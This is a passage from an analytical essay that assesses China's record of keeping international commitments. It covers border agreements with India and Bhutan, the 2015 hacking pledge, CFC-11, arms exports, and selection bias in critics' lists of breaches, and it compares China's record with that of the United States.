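The 1993 agreement required China and India, when necessary, to "jointly check and determine" the parts of the line on which they differed. Article X of the 1996 agreement went further and called for them to exchange maps showing where each thought the line was, as the Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, notes in its review of the agreements. In the same article, the two sides acknowledged that some of the other clauses could not fully work until they agreed where the line was.

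China and India exchanged maps of the middle sector, the least disputed one, in 2000. In 2002 officials compared maps of the western sector, found that they differed widely, and did not continue the exchange. In the 2005 protocol, the two governments still expected to clarify the Line of Actual Control soon. By 2013 they had stopped promising to do so and were writing rules for areas with "no common understanding" of the line.

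India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed resuming the work in 2015. A Chinese official replied that earlier attempts had run into difficulties and that Beijing preferred a code of conduct. That reply is hard to reconcile with article X, in which China had agreed to speed up the work. But the article set no deadline, and both governments had a motive to draw maps that claimed more territory, since a modest claim might count against them in a final settlement.

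### What happened in 2020

In the spring of 2020, Chinese forces increased their patrols and set up new outposts in the Galwan Valley, at Gogra and Hot Springs, and near Pangong Lake. Blasko (2024) studied the deployment using Google Earth images and judged in *A Baseline Assessment of the PLA Army's Border Reinforcement Operations* that these moves probably stayed within China's territorial claims. Staying within those claims is a weak defence, because the 1993 agreement requires each side to respect the line of control, whatever it claims beyond that line.

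Chinese and Indian soldiers came to blows in early May. On June 6 senior commanders agreed on steps to separate their forces. On the night of June 15, troops from the two sides fought in the Galwan Valley with fists, clubs and rocks. Twenty Indian soldiers died and 76 were injured, according to Liu. Indian officials said the deaths came from severe wounds and exposure to the cold, Setopati reported. China gave no figure for eight months and then acknowledged four deaths.

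In late August Indian troops occupied heights south of Pangong Lake. On September 7 soldiers fired warning shots in the same area, the first gunfire on the line since 1975. Each government said the other side had fired.

### Who crossed the line?

Each government accused the other of violating the 1993 agreement, as The China Project's *China accuses India of ‘vile’ acts on border* noted. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2020* (2020), Zhao said that the Line of Actual Control was clear in the west and that the Galwan Valley lay on the Chinese side. He accused India of building roads and bridges across the line since April, and said Indian troops had crossed it on May 6 and June 15.

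India gave its version the next day. In the Indian Embassy in Dublin's *Portion of the Transcript on the India-China Border Issue* (2020), a spokesman says China obstructed normal Indian patrols in the valley in early May and then tried to put up structures just across the line. He says Indian troops are "fully familiar" with where the line runs and have never acted beyond it. India had also objected that China's claim to the valley contradicted China's past position (Indian Embassy in Berlin, 2020).

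China and India both say that the Line of Actual Control is clear, but they put it in different places. The 1993 agreement includes a clause on checking the line jointly, which would have been unnecessary if the line were as clear as they say.

*Satellite images show positions surrounding deadly China–India clash*, published in The Strategist by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) three days after the fight, reported that China had kept no positions in the Galwan Valley until May, although it controlled several kilometres of it. It then moved in up to 1,000 soldiers, apparently in response to new Indian positions near the line and a road to supply them. This supports Zhao's complaint that India was building close to the line, but the 1993 agreement does not forbid building on one's own side.

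The images also disproved Indian media reports that thousands of Chinese soldiers had camped on Indian-held ground. At Hot Springs, however, a dirt track led from the most forward Chinese positions to almost a kilometre beyond the line, and a second track formed a loop that resembled a regular patrol route. If the analysis placed the line correctly, Chinese patrols were breaking the most basic clause of the 1993 agreement.

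The extent of China's incursion at Pangong Lake in May 2020 depends heavily on whose version of the Line of Actual Control one uses. Ridges called "fingers" run down to the lake's north shore. India puts the line at Finger 8, while Blasko draws it at Finger 4, several kilometres further west. That May, China built 53 forward positions and about 500 structures, mostly between Fingers 4 and 5, where it had previously kept no permanent force. This was a large incursion by India's line, but most of it was on the Chinese side of Blasko's. Blasko counted at least four maps in the Indian media that put the fingers in different places. India had kept permanent posts further west, between Fingers 3 and 4, for at least ten years.

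### Forces, and the fight itself

India's stronger charge is that China massed soldiers and weapons from early May 2020, contrary to the clause limiting forces to a "minimum level" compatible with friendly relations. Blasko found that by the end of the year China had built fortified positions for a reinforced division, some of them 20 miles behind the line. He calls it China's largest near-combat deployment since the end of its border conflict with Vietnam. A deployment of that size exceeds the minimum level wherever the line runs.

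Much of the deployment came after June 15, when China could say it was responding to a dangerous situation, and India also sent large numbers of troops. But the Chinese positions at Pangong were already in place in May. The 2013 agreement lets either side ask the other to explain a doubtful activity, and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in December 2020 that Beijing had given five different explanations. On the available evidence, China breached this clause first.

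It is much harder to say who broke the rules on the night of the fight. The Chinese military said that Indian troops had "broken their promises", in a statement that the Foreign Ministry read out. According to ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian, India had promised on June 6 not to patrol or build beyond the mouth of the Galwan river, and the two sides had agreed to put an observation post on each side of the river mouth. India says that both sides had agreed to respect the Line of Actual Control and not change the status quo. It did not address the alleged deal on the posts, and neither government has published a text of what was agreed.

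Both accounts describe a fight over Chinese structures that Indian troops wanted removed, and The Strategist reached a similar view. It placed the structures on a sandbank that seems to straddle the Line of Actual Control and probably housed fewer than 50 Chinese soldiers. China was breaking the 1993 agreement by keeping the structures there if they were on India's side, but if they were on China's side, the Indian troops who came to remove them had crossed the line.

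Deccan Herald described satellite pictures showing that China had brought machinery into the Galwan Valley and cut a trail into a mountainside in the days before the clash. This fits India's claim that China planned the attack, but it also fits ordinary construction, and no image shows who started the fighting.

The 2005 protocol required both sides in a face-off to stop, return to their bases and leave the dispute to their headquarters. Neither did so on the night of the Galwan clash, so both probably breached the protocol, though whichever side attacked first bears much more of the blame.

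### The firearms rule

Soldiers died in the Galwan clash on June 15, 2020, but nobody fired a shot. According to Firstpost, the Indian government cited the 1996 and 2005 agreements to explain why its troops had not used their guns. Firstpost wrote that the deaths might show China's "complete disregard" for the 1996 ban on using military force.

Firstpost has a point, since beating people to death is a use of force. Soldiers who bring clubs because they may not shoot are circumventing the firearms rule. But the rule still held even when hundreds of angry men were fighting in the dark. Gunfire would probably have killed many more people and could have started a wider war between two nuclear powers.

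Fear of such a war may explain the restraint better than respect for a treaty does. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the agreement gave soldiers a simple rule and more than twenty years of practice in following it, and fear gave them a reason to obey. The ban on shooting was also easier to follow and check than the clause on troop numbers, because it didn't depend on where the border lay and the other side would notice a violation immediately.

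The rule against opening fire lasted another twelve weeks. In September, at least one side broke it by firing shots into the air, which caused no reported casualties. Three days later, the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to abide by all the existing agreements. Either government can leave the 1996 agreement on six months' notice, and neither has done so. ASPI's *Mapping Doklam* therefore goes too far when it describes the Galwan clash as the end of three decades of confidence-building and border agreements.

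### Buffer zones

Separating the armies took four years. The two sides pulled back from the site of the clash in July 2020, from Pangong Lake in February 2021, from Gogra that August and from a point near Hot Springs in September 2022. In these places they created buffer zones that neither army patrols. At Pangong, for example, Chinese troops moved east of Finger 8 and Indian troops moved back to a base near Finger 3.

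A buffer zone makes the exact line matter less, because troops who stay out of the zone can't clash there. But in some places the zones disadvantaged India more than China, because they included ground that Indian soldiers had regularly patrolled. An Indian police officer wrote in January 2023 that Indian forces no longer had a presence at 26 of their 65 patrol points in eastern Ladakh, as India calls this part of the frontier.

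China seems to have carried out most of the withdrawals, but outsiders can't easily check all of them. A week after the Hot Springs announcement in 2022, Blasko found the Chinese camp nearest the line still active and intact. This does not prove a breach, because the governments had not said exactly which positions they would remove. China also kept building behind the line. *Are China and India bound for another deadly border clash?* (Pollock and Symon, 2023) reported new Chinese military infrastructure in Aksai Chin.

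### The October 2024 arrangement

On October 21, 2024, India announced an arrangement for the last two friction points, Depsang and Demchok, and Modi met Xi in Russia two days later. The arrangement restored patrolling and grazing in both places, according to The Pioneer's *India-China Boundary Talks* (2026). RNA Media's *Elephant-Dragon Tango* reported that both armies have since coordinated their patrols. This makes surprise encounters less likely. The arrangement did not reopen the earlier buffer zones. Neither government has published its text, so outsiders can judge compliance only from official statements and satellite images.

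### Troops and talks in 2025–26

India's defence ministry says China significantly reduced its deployment along the Indian border in 2025 (Pasricha, 2026, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*). India has little reason to portray China favourably, so its report is fairly good evidence of a real reduction, but its size is uncertain. Hindustan Times (2026) reported in *Chinese troop deployment along LAC fell in 2025, says defence ministry report* that China had ten brigades along the Line of Actual Control and ten more further away.

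Nair (2026), in *China Reduced Troop Deployment Along LAC in 2025, Says Defence Ministry Report*, puts the Chinese force at 40,000 to 50,000, compared with a reported 60,000 or more in Ladakh alone before October 2024. The newer figure appears to represent ten brigades of 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers each, so it may leave out the other ten brigades. The older figure is also doubtful, since Blasko estimated only about 20,000 Chinese troops in and around Aksai Chin at any one time.

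India gave no figure for its own troops and called their deployment "robust". Both countries are still building roads that would let them bring soldiers back quickly. Arun Sahgal, a retired Indian brigadier, told Pasricha that India could not scale down its defences whatever the troop numbers.

Talks on settling the border have moved slowly. At the 25th round in Beijing on August 25, 2026, the two sides agreed to keep seeking a political settlement, according to IANS's *India and China to continue work on seeking political settlement of boundary* (2026). Xinhua's *China, India hold special representatives talks on boundary question in Beijing* (2026) reported that they want a "package solution" and will meet again in India in 2027. Open Magazine's *Beyond the LAC* (2026) described a shift from managing the Line of Actual Control to drawing a border. The Pioneer was less hopeful because the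 statement from the talks dropped the previous year's idea of an "early harvest" of quick agreements on easier stretches.

Relations improved further in September, when Xi visited India for the first time in seven years. But The Pioneer also described reports that patrols had come face to face near Taksing, in Arunachal Pradesh, in late July, and that Chinese personnel had returned in August and pitched tents. India's defence establishment called the claim unverified. In November, military commanders finished nearly ten days of talks on easing tension along the Arunachal frontier before winter, according to Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026). The 2024 arrangement covers two places on the western part of the border, while Taksing is in the east.

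### Bhutan

China's other unsettled land border is with Bhutan, a small Himalayan kingdom between India and Tibet. In a 1998 treaty, the two countries agreed to uphold the border as it stood before March 1959 and to take no unilateral action to change the status quo. This promise is stricter than those China made to India because it covers construction on disputed ground as well as troop movements.

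In June 2017 Chinese soldiers began extending a road across Doklam, a plateau that both China and Bhutan claim. Bhutan called this a direct violation of its agreements with China. Indian troops crossed into Doklam to stop the work because the road led towards a ridge overlooking India's narrow land link to its north-eastern states. The stand-off ended after more than ten weeks, when Indian troops withdrew and China stopped extending the road there.

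China replied that Doklam was Chinese under an 1890 convention between Britain and the Qing empire, to which Bhutan was not a party. Even if China is right about ownership, this hardly answers the complaint. The 1998 treaty protects the status quo until China and Bhutan settle who owns what, and a new military road plainly changes the status quo.

Chinese construction later spread well beyond the road. Robert Barnett, a historian of Tibet, reported in 2024 that since 2016 China had built 22 villages and smaller settlements on land that Bhutan traditionally showed as its own, eight of them in the Doklam area. China says it is building on its own territory. As with the road, that argument concerns ownership, and the villages did not exist in 1959. If Barnett has located them correctly, they breach the 1998 treaty more clearly than anything China did at Galwan breaches its agreements with India.

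Bhutan's government has not pursued the accusation. In 2023 its then prime minister, Lotay Tshering, told a Belgian newspaper that the Chinese facilities were not in Bhutan. His statement counts in China's favour, although Bhutan has fewer than a million people and was negotiating a border with China at the time.

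## Whether the usual cases are a fair sample

Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that the cases they list fairly represent how China treats its commitments. Most such lists leave out the twelve land borders China has settled, which is a reason to doubt the premise. But a defender of China's record who cited only the borders would also be choosing cases by their outcome.

### What a list of four breaches shows

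Suppose a state has made 100 commitments and has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. About 99 per cent of the time, it will break at least four. A state with a 50 per cent chance of breaking each one will almost always break at least four too, so a critic's list of four breaches could come from either state.

| Chance of breaking each commitment | Chance of at least four breaches in 100 commitments |
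|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Practically 100 per cent |

Four breaches suggest that a state with 100 commitments is not among the most reliable, since a state with a 1 per cent chance of breaking each one would rarely break four or more. This evidence weakens as the number of commitments grows. China says it has signed more than 600 conventions and amendments. With 600 commitments and the same 1 per cent chance of breaking each, a state would have an 85 per cent chance of at least four breaches.

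Four breaches would be strong evidence if someone had picked the four commitments without knowing how they turned out. A state that breaks 10 per cent of its commitments would break all four in one such sample out of 10,000, compared with one in 16 for a state that breaks half. Stokes was explaining why Washington had lost trust in Beijing, and that explanation doesn't require a random sample. But Yu claims that China uses the same method in every case, which needs much better evidence than a list of cases.

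Real breaches are not independent, so the percentages are only rough estimates. Two of Stokes's four cases come from a single press conference in September 2015, and one change of policy can undo several commitments at once.

### Should serious cases count for more?

A critic can reply that counting kept commitments is a poor way to judge trustworthiness, because one serious breach can outweigh many minor commitments kept. The freedoms of millions of people in Hong Kong matter more than a convention on postal rates, and an AI agreement worth having would also be a serious commitment.

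This seems right, but the critic has to decide which commitments are serious before checking whether China kept them. Calling a commitment serious because China broke it would reintroduce selection bias. If the test is how much was at stake, the list must also include high-stakes commitments that China kept, such as the division of an island beside the Russian city of Khabarovsk.

### Easy promises

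China's defenders have the opposite problem, because a state can raise its compliance rate by promising very little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made this argument about treaties in general. It was a response to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and inferred that enforcement hardly matters.

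In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Governments that are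 unwilling to punish one another will therefore tend to sign shallow treaties and then keep them. Under SALT II, a US–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, for example, each side could have increased its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent without breaking the limits.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found a similar problem in the records of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted it restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for countries that had not. But much of the change came before countries signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. After allowing for other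 differences between countries, those about to sign behaved much like those that had already signed.

Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The patients who take it already differ from those who don't, so comparing their health afterwards reveals little about the drug's effect.

Beth Simmons, whose earlier estimate von Stein was challenging, replied with Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They argue that a treaty can attract the governments most willing to comply and also hold them to it when they are later tempted to stop. A government may also remove its restrictions early because it plans to sign. Simmons had found that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, while von Stein put the effect at 13. Simmons and Hopkins traced most of that gap to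 other statistical choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction. The treaty therefore probably had some effect, but both sides accept that countries do not sign at random, which is enough to make a raw compliance rate misleading.

China has clearly avoided some difficult commitments. It struck the subsidy provisions from a trade deal, and its current soybean target is close to what it used to buy. If China signs only what it intends to do anyway, its signature is good evidence that it will comply. But its compliance with easy agreements is a poor guide to whether it would keep one that required it to give up something it wants.

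Downs and colleagues' argument also partly supports the critics. They expect selection to distort a set of violations less than a set of treaties, because states are more tempted to violate deep treaties, so these turn up often among the violations. On this view, the critics' list is a bad guide to how often China breaks commitments but a better guide to which kinds it breaks. A forecaster would still need to know how many deep commitments China kept.

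### The 2015 hacking pledge

Stokes wrote in Defense One that senior US National Security Agency officials had confirmed the early reports of Chinese violations. That account could be accurate but still omit much of what happened.

FireEye, an American security company, studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that more than 70 intrusions were active in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016. The monthly counts overlap because an intrusion can last for months. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

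Xi's pledge explains at most part of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before he made it. FireEye attributed the change to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Xi may have promised something that was already happening, much like the countries in von Stein's data. Still, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) argues that the pledge made it much easier for other governments to adopt the same rule.

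The intrusions did not stop altogether. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some of these intrusions may not have violated the pledge, which covered the theft of intellectual property for economic advantage but not ordinary spying. One group collected data about navigation software at an American technology company, which could help a commercial rival or a missile designer. In several other cases, FireEye saw hackers enter a network but did not see them take anything. FireEye's figures also depend on which companies were its customers, and it doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups.

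The later evidence is worse for China. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of a group called APT10, who they said had worked with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the group broke into firms that manage computer systems for other businesses, then used stolen passwords to reach those firms' clients, including a biotechnology company, a mining company and a financial institution. The alleged campaign began in about 2014, covered at least 12 countries and was part of activity that continued into 2018.

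Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged hacking "violates the commitment that China made", Geller reported. Britain said it also broke promises China made to London and to the G20 in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. Beijing denied the accusation. No court had tested the evidence because the two accused men were at large.

According to Courthouse News, Rosenstein also said that Chinese economic espionage had grown steadily since the 2015 agreement. That is hard to reconcile with FireEye's figures for the first nine months, but fewer intrusions do not necessarily mean less theft, because hackers who get into one service provider can reach dozens of companies.

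Chinese commercial hacking most likely fell sharply before the pledge, stayed low for a while and then picked up again. If the American charges are even roughly right, China broke the pledge. But this pattern weakens the case that Xi never meant to keep it, because the reports of early violations came when Chinese hacking was near its lowest level in years. Those violations could reflect selective cheating, or poor control over groups used to working for themselves.

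### The banned gas CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty agreed in 1987, ended its production worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, which suggested someone was making it again.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to China. They combined readings from monitoring stations on islands in South Korea and Japan with wind models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and most of its increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale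 CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* says that the campaign group's investigators had found widespread illegal use of the gas by Chinese foam makers the year before.

Emissions from eastern China rose from about 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 15,000 in 2014–2017, then fell to 5,000 in 2019, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits a Chinese crackdown for the fall. The crackdown may not explain all of it, because measurements of related chemicals suggest that production was already dropping in 2017 and 2018, and the scientists did not announce their discovery until 2018.

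Nobody has shown that Beijing approved of the illegal production. But each country in the protocol must end production on its own territory, so China was in breach even if its officials knew nothing about the factories. It then returned to compliance, and the improvement seems to have lasted. Ma, Chen and colleagues found in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) that Chinese emissions of a related banned gas fell by 72 per cent between 2016 and 2024. IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* describes how the government tightened its controls on such gases again in February 2026.

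Downs and colleagues treat the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty because most of the early cuts came before countries ratified it. They wrote in 1996, long before the treaty's ban applied to Chinese foam makers, some of whom evidently ignored it.

Which cases come to light also depends on where emissions are monitored. China's CFC-11 emissions were discovered partly because two good monitoring stations are downwind of it. NOAA could not identify the regions responsible for the remaining emissions, because the global monitoring network has gaps. For a related gas, Ma and colleagues found that about three-quarters of global emissions in 2024 had no identified source country. Another government may have had the same problem with illegal factories without being noticed.

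### Missile and nuclear exports

Stokes's list also omits China's promises about weapons exports, on which its record is mixed. In 1992 China told the United States it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports. The next year Washington imposed sanctions after concluding that China had sent missile technology to Pakistan. In 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In 2000 it promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published a list of controlled exports.

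Sales of complete missiles became rare after that, but sales of parts and materials continued. The United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme in 2024. Such sanctions rarely come with published evidence, and they don't establish whether Beijing approved a sale or failed to prevent it. After thirty years of American complaints, however, Beijing has little excuse for not knowing about these sales.

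China did better on nuclear exports to Iran. In 1997 it promised Washington that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and cancelled the sale of a uranium processing plant. American officials have generally believed that China kept that promise, although Iran later built the plant with the help of Chinese designs.

Pakistan is again the harder case. In 1996, after one of its state firms had sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium, China promised not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules bar most nuclear sales to Pakistan, but it later agreed to build two more reactors there. Beijing said an older agreement covered the reactors, which the United States disputed. The deal looks a lot like a way around the group's rules, although the reactors are open to inspectors.

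### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

China carried out its last announced nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, but it is not in force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China's moratorium on testing is therefore a political pledge. Under the Vienna Convention, a country that has signed a treaty and intends to ratify it must also avoid defeating the treaty's purpose before then.

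In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of using methods that muffle the shock waves from such tests. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. American officials then cited a faint tremor recorded in Kazakhstan, but the organisation said the signals were too weak for it to identify their cause. China denied the accusation.

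A very small or well-muffled test could escape detection, and the United States may have unpublished intelligence. It also had a motive to accuse China, because President Trump had announced a few months earlier that he wanted to resume American testing. The allegation is unproven, so it belongs on neither side's list for now.

China has conducted no known larger nuclear test in thirty years, and this belongs on the list of kept commitments. It had carried out about 45 tests when it stopped, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It has since greatly enlarged its arsenal, and its weapons designers would surely have liked more data, so the moratorium is one of the deeper commitments China has kept.

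### Six cases under two rules

People who agree on which cases to include can still disagree about how well China has kept its commitments. The American and Chinese trade officials who report on each other every year have little reason to look for compliance. Critics can measure Chinese hacking against a baseline of zero, while defenders can use the 2014 peak. People may also disagree about whether a commitment counts as kept if China met it late or only after losing a case.

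Two simple rules can be used to score each commitment as kept or not kept, with no score for "partly kept". Under the strict rule, China kept a commitment only if it did everything the other party could reasonably have expected, on time and without being forced. Under the lenient rule, China kept a commitment if its conduct fits a defensible reading of the words, or if it later corrected a breach.

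| Commitment | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| WTO limits on rare earth export restrictions | Broken, since China imposed taxes and quotas it had agreed not to use | Kept, since it removed them after losing the case |
| Xi's statement on the Spratlys | Broken, since China deployed anti-ship missiles | Kept, since Xi described only a present intention |
| Joint Declaration on Hong Kong | Broken | Broken, since the limits on speech and assembly remain |
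| Border settlement with Tajikistan | Kept | Kept |
| Hacking pledge | Broken | Broken, if the American charges are right, since China has not corrected the breach |
| Ban on CFC-11 | Broken, since production resumed after 2010 | Kept, since emissions returned to their earlier level |
| **Total kept** | **1 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

The same conduct can therefore make China look like a habitual cheat or a fairly reliable partner, depending on which total is used. These six cases are not a random sample, so neither total can be used to estimate how often China keeps its commitments.

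Both rules have faults. The strict rule treats a government that ends a breach within a few years the same as one that never does. The lenient rule rewards a government for breaking a promise until somebody wins a case against it, and applying it to the Spratlys is too kind to Xi. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a temporary breach does. The CFC-11 emissions probably did little lasting damage to the ozone layer because they ended fairly soon, so late compliance was worth a lot. Late compliance does much less for a bookshop owner who has already spent months in custody.

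Premise 3 fails if it means that China breaks most of what it signs, because the evidence does not come close to showing that. The weaker claim that China has broken several commitments that mattered a great deal to the other party is true under either rule, though fewer commitments count as broken under the lenient one.

### Comparing China with the United States

To show that China is unusually untrustworthy, critics need a base rate, which here means how often powerful states in general break serious commitments. If other great powers behave in much the same way, China's record is mostly evidence about great powers, and communism or Chinese culture does little to explain it.

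The closest American parallel to China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea award is the Nicaragua case. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and supporting an armed rebellion. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States announced that its consent to the court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. It had promised six months' notice before withdrawing consent, and the court held it to that promise. The United States then stopped taking part, lost on most of the main issues in 1986, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

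The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was a political commitment in which the United States, China and other powers promised Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but Trump pulled the United States out in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. American defenders of the decision say that the deal was bad and that no president can bind the next without Congress. The second argument is correct under American law, but it gives other governments a good reason to discount presidential promises.

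The United States arguably has a worse record than China of complying with WTO rulings. In 2005 Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and two decades later the United States had still not settled with it. Brazil won a case over cotton subsidies, and the United States paid it hundreds of millions of dollars while leaving the subsidies largely in place for years. WTO arbitrators have twice set amounts by which China may retaliate against the United States for failing to comply with rulings. No country obtained such permission against China in China's first two decades as a member.

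Democracies also cheated under the naval limitation system of the 1920s. Downs and colleagues note that the treaty let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and that both weighed closer to 36,000. American officials relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against attack. Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. That secrecy undermines R Street's use of Japan as an example of open defection.

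These American cases have the same defect as Stokes's list, because somebody picked them for their outcome. It would be fairer to define a class of cases first and then check all of them. In 2016 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison tried something like this with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He argued that none of them had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in their own view, infringed their sovereignty or national security. That may be slightly too strong, since Russia refused to take part in a case about a Greenpeace ship it had seized but paid the Netherlands compensation in 2019. Even so, China's response to the 2016 award looks fairly ordinary for a great power.

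The comparison is less useful for commitments that no court has examined. American journalists, courts and members of Congress expose many of their own government's breaches, while China punishes people who try to do the same. A count of known breaches could therefore make the United States look worse compared with China than it really is.

A high base rate does not excuse a breach. The American conduct towards Nicaragua did not help Filipino fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, and Britain's complaint about Hong Kong would be just as valid if every other state broke its treaties. A high base rate also does not make an agreement with China any safer. Suppose that China and the United States would each break a given kind of agreement 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Neither could fairly call the other unusually dishonest, but the chance that at least one would break the agreement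 is 51 per cent.

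## Explanations of when China keeps or breaks commitments

Even if China breaks serious commitments about as often as other great powers do, its partners still need to know which ones it is likely to break. A good explanation has to account for both the commitments China has kept and those it has broken, and let partners identify the risky ones in advance.

### Unrest at home

Fravel wanted to explain why China gave up so much land in its border settlements. In his theory, a government with a territorial dispute can use force, offer a compromise, or keep its claim and wait. Waiting is usually safest, because governments can lose wars and concessions are unpopular at home. But an unresolved dispute spoils relations with the neighbour, and that does more harm when a rebellion breaks out near the border and the government needs the neighbour to stop helping the rebels. The government may then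 give up land in return for the neighbour's cooperation.

Fravel traces China's compromises to four periods of domestic instability: the revolt in Tibet, the failure of Mao's Great Leap Forward, the upheaval after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and separatist violence in Xinjiang. He adds that such compromises are not necessarily benign, since leaders often cooperate abroad to repress people at home.

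The theory predicts when China will sign a border treaty, but explains little about whether China will keep it twenty years later, when the rebellion is over and China no longer needs the neighbour's help.

### Issues close to the regime's survival

The American political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace start with an issue's centrality, meaning how closely the Chinese government thinks the issue affects its own survival. In their account, the Communist Party has based its claim to rule since Mao's death on nationalism, economic growth and public safety, so an issue is central if it touches one of these. They also consider heterogeneity, meaning how divided people and institutions inside China are about the issue.

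On an issue central to the regime's survival, leaders who give way to foreigners risk a backlash at home, so they are more likely to act alone. If domestic interests are divided, Beijing may still sign an agreement, but the ministries, provinces and firms that lose from it will obstruct it. Taiwan is central and Chinese opinion on it is fairly united, so Beijing has hardly any room for concessions. UN peacekeeping is neither central nor divisive, and China moved from opposing it in the 1970s to contributing troops. Missile exports are not central, but a few firms profit from them, so the theory expects sales that break China's promises.

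An issue can also become more or less central over time. At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, China resisted binding limits on its emissions because it feared they would slow growth. Smog then became a public health scandal, partly because the American embassy was publishing hourly readings of Beijing's air. In 2014 Xi agreed with Obama that China's emissions would stop growing by 2030. When the economy slowed in 2018, Beijing loosened its pollution rules.

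### Several international orders

Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*, argues that there are several international orders, with different and sometimes contradictory rules. American officials often ask whether China supports the rules-based international order, as if there were only one. China most strongly supports the rules on sovereignty and the UN's central role. It gives the least support to rules on political rights, and Johnston thinks its record there has become considerably worse under Xi.

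China's record on trade is mixed. By one index, its barriers to trade in services fell in eight of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018, rose in ten, mostly slightly, and stayed the same in four. Johnston's *China in a World of Orders* (2019) applies the same approach to military affairs, the environment and information.

Much of this describes China's behaviour without explaining it. "Moderate support" for trade rules, for example, summarises a mixed record and doesn't help an exporter predict which promise China will break next. But Johnston also points to a mechanism by which Beijing, when two orders conflict, uses the rules it likes against the ones it dislikes. For instance, it cites sovereignty when other governments ask about civil liberties. He calls China's conduct in the South China Sea an obvious outlier, so he doesn't claim the scheme explains everything.

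### Ambiguity, capacity and penalties

Some theories of compliance apply to any state. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) argues that governments generally mean to keep their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. They more often fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or the changes take longer than the negotiators allowed. Any state can keep a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, since only states test nuclear weapons. But a government needs laws, inspectors and money to comply with a pollution treaty, because private firms do the polluting. On this view, clearer rules, technical help and better monitoring should do more good than punishment.

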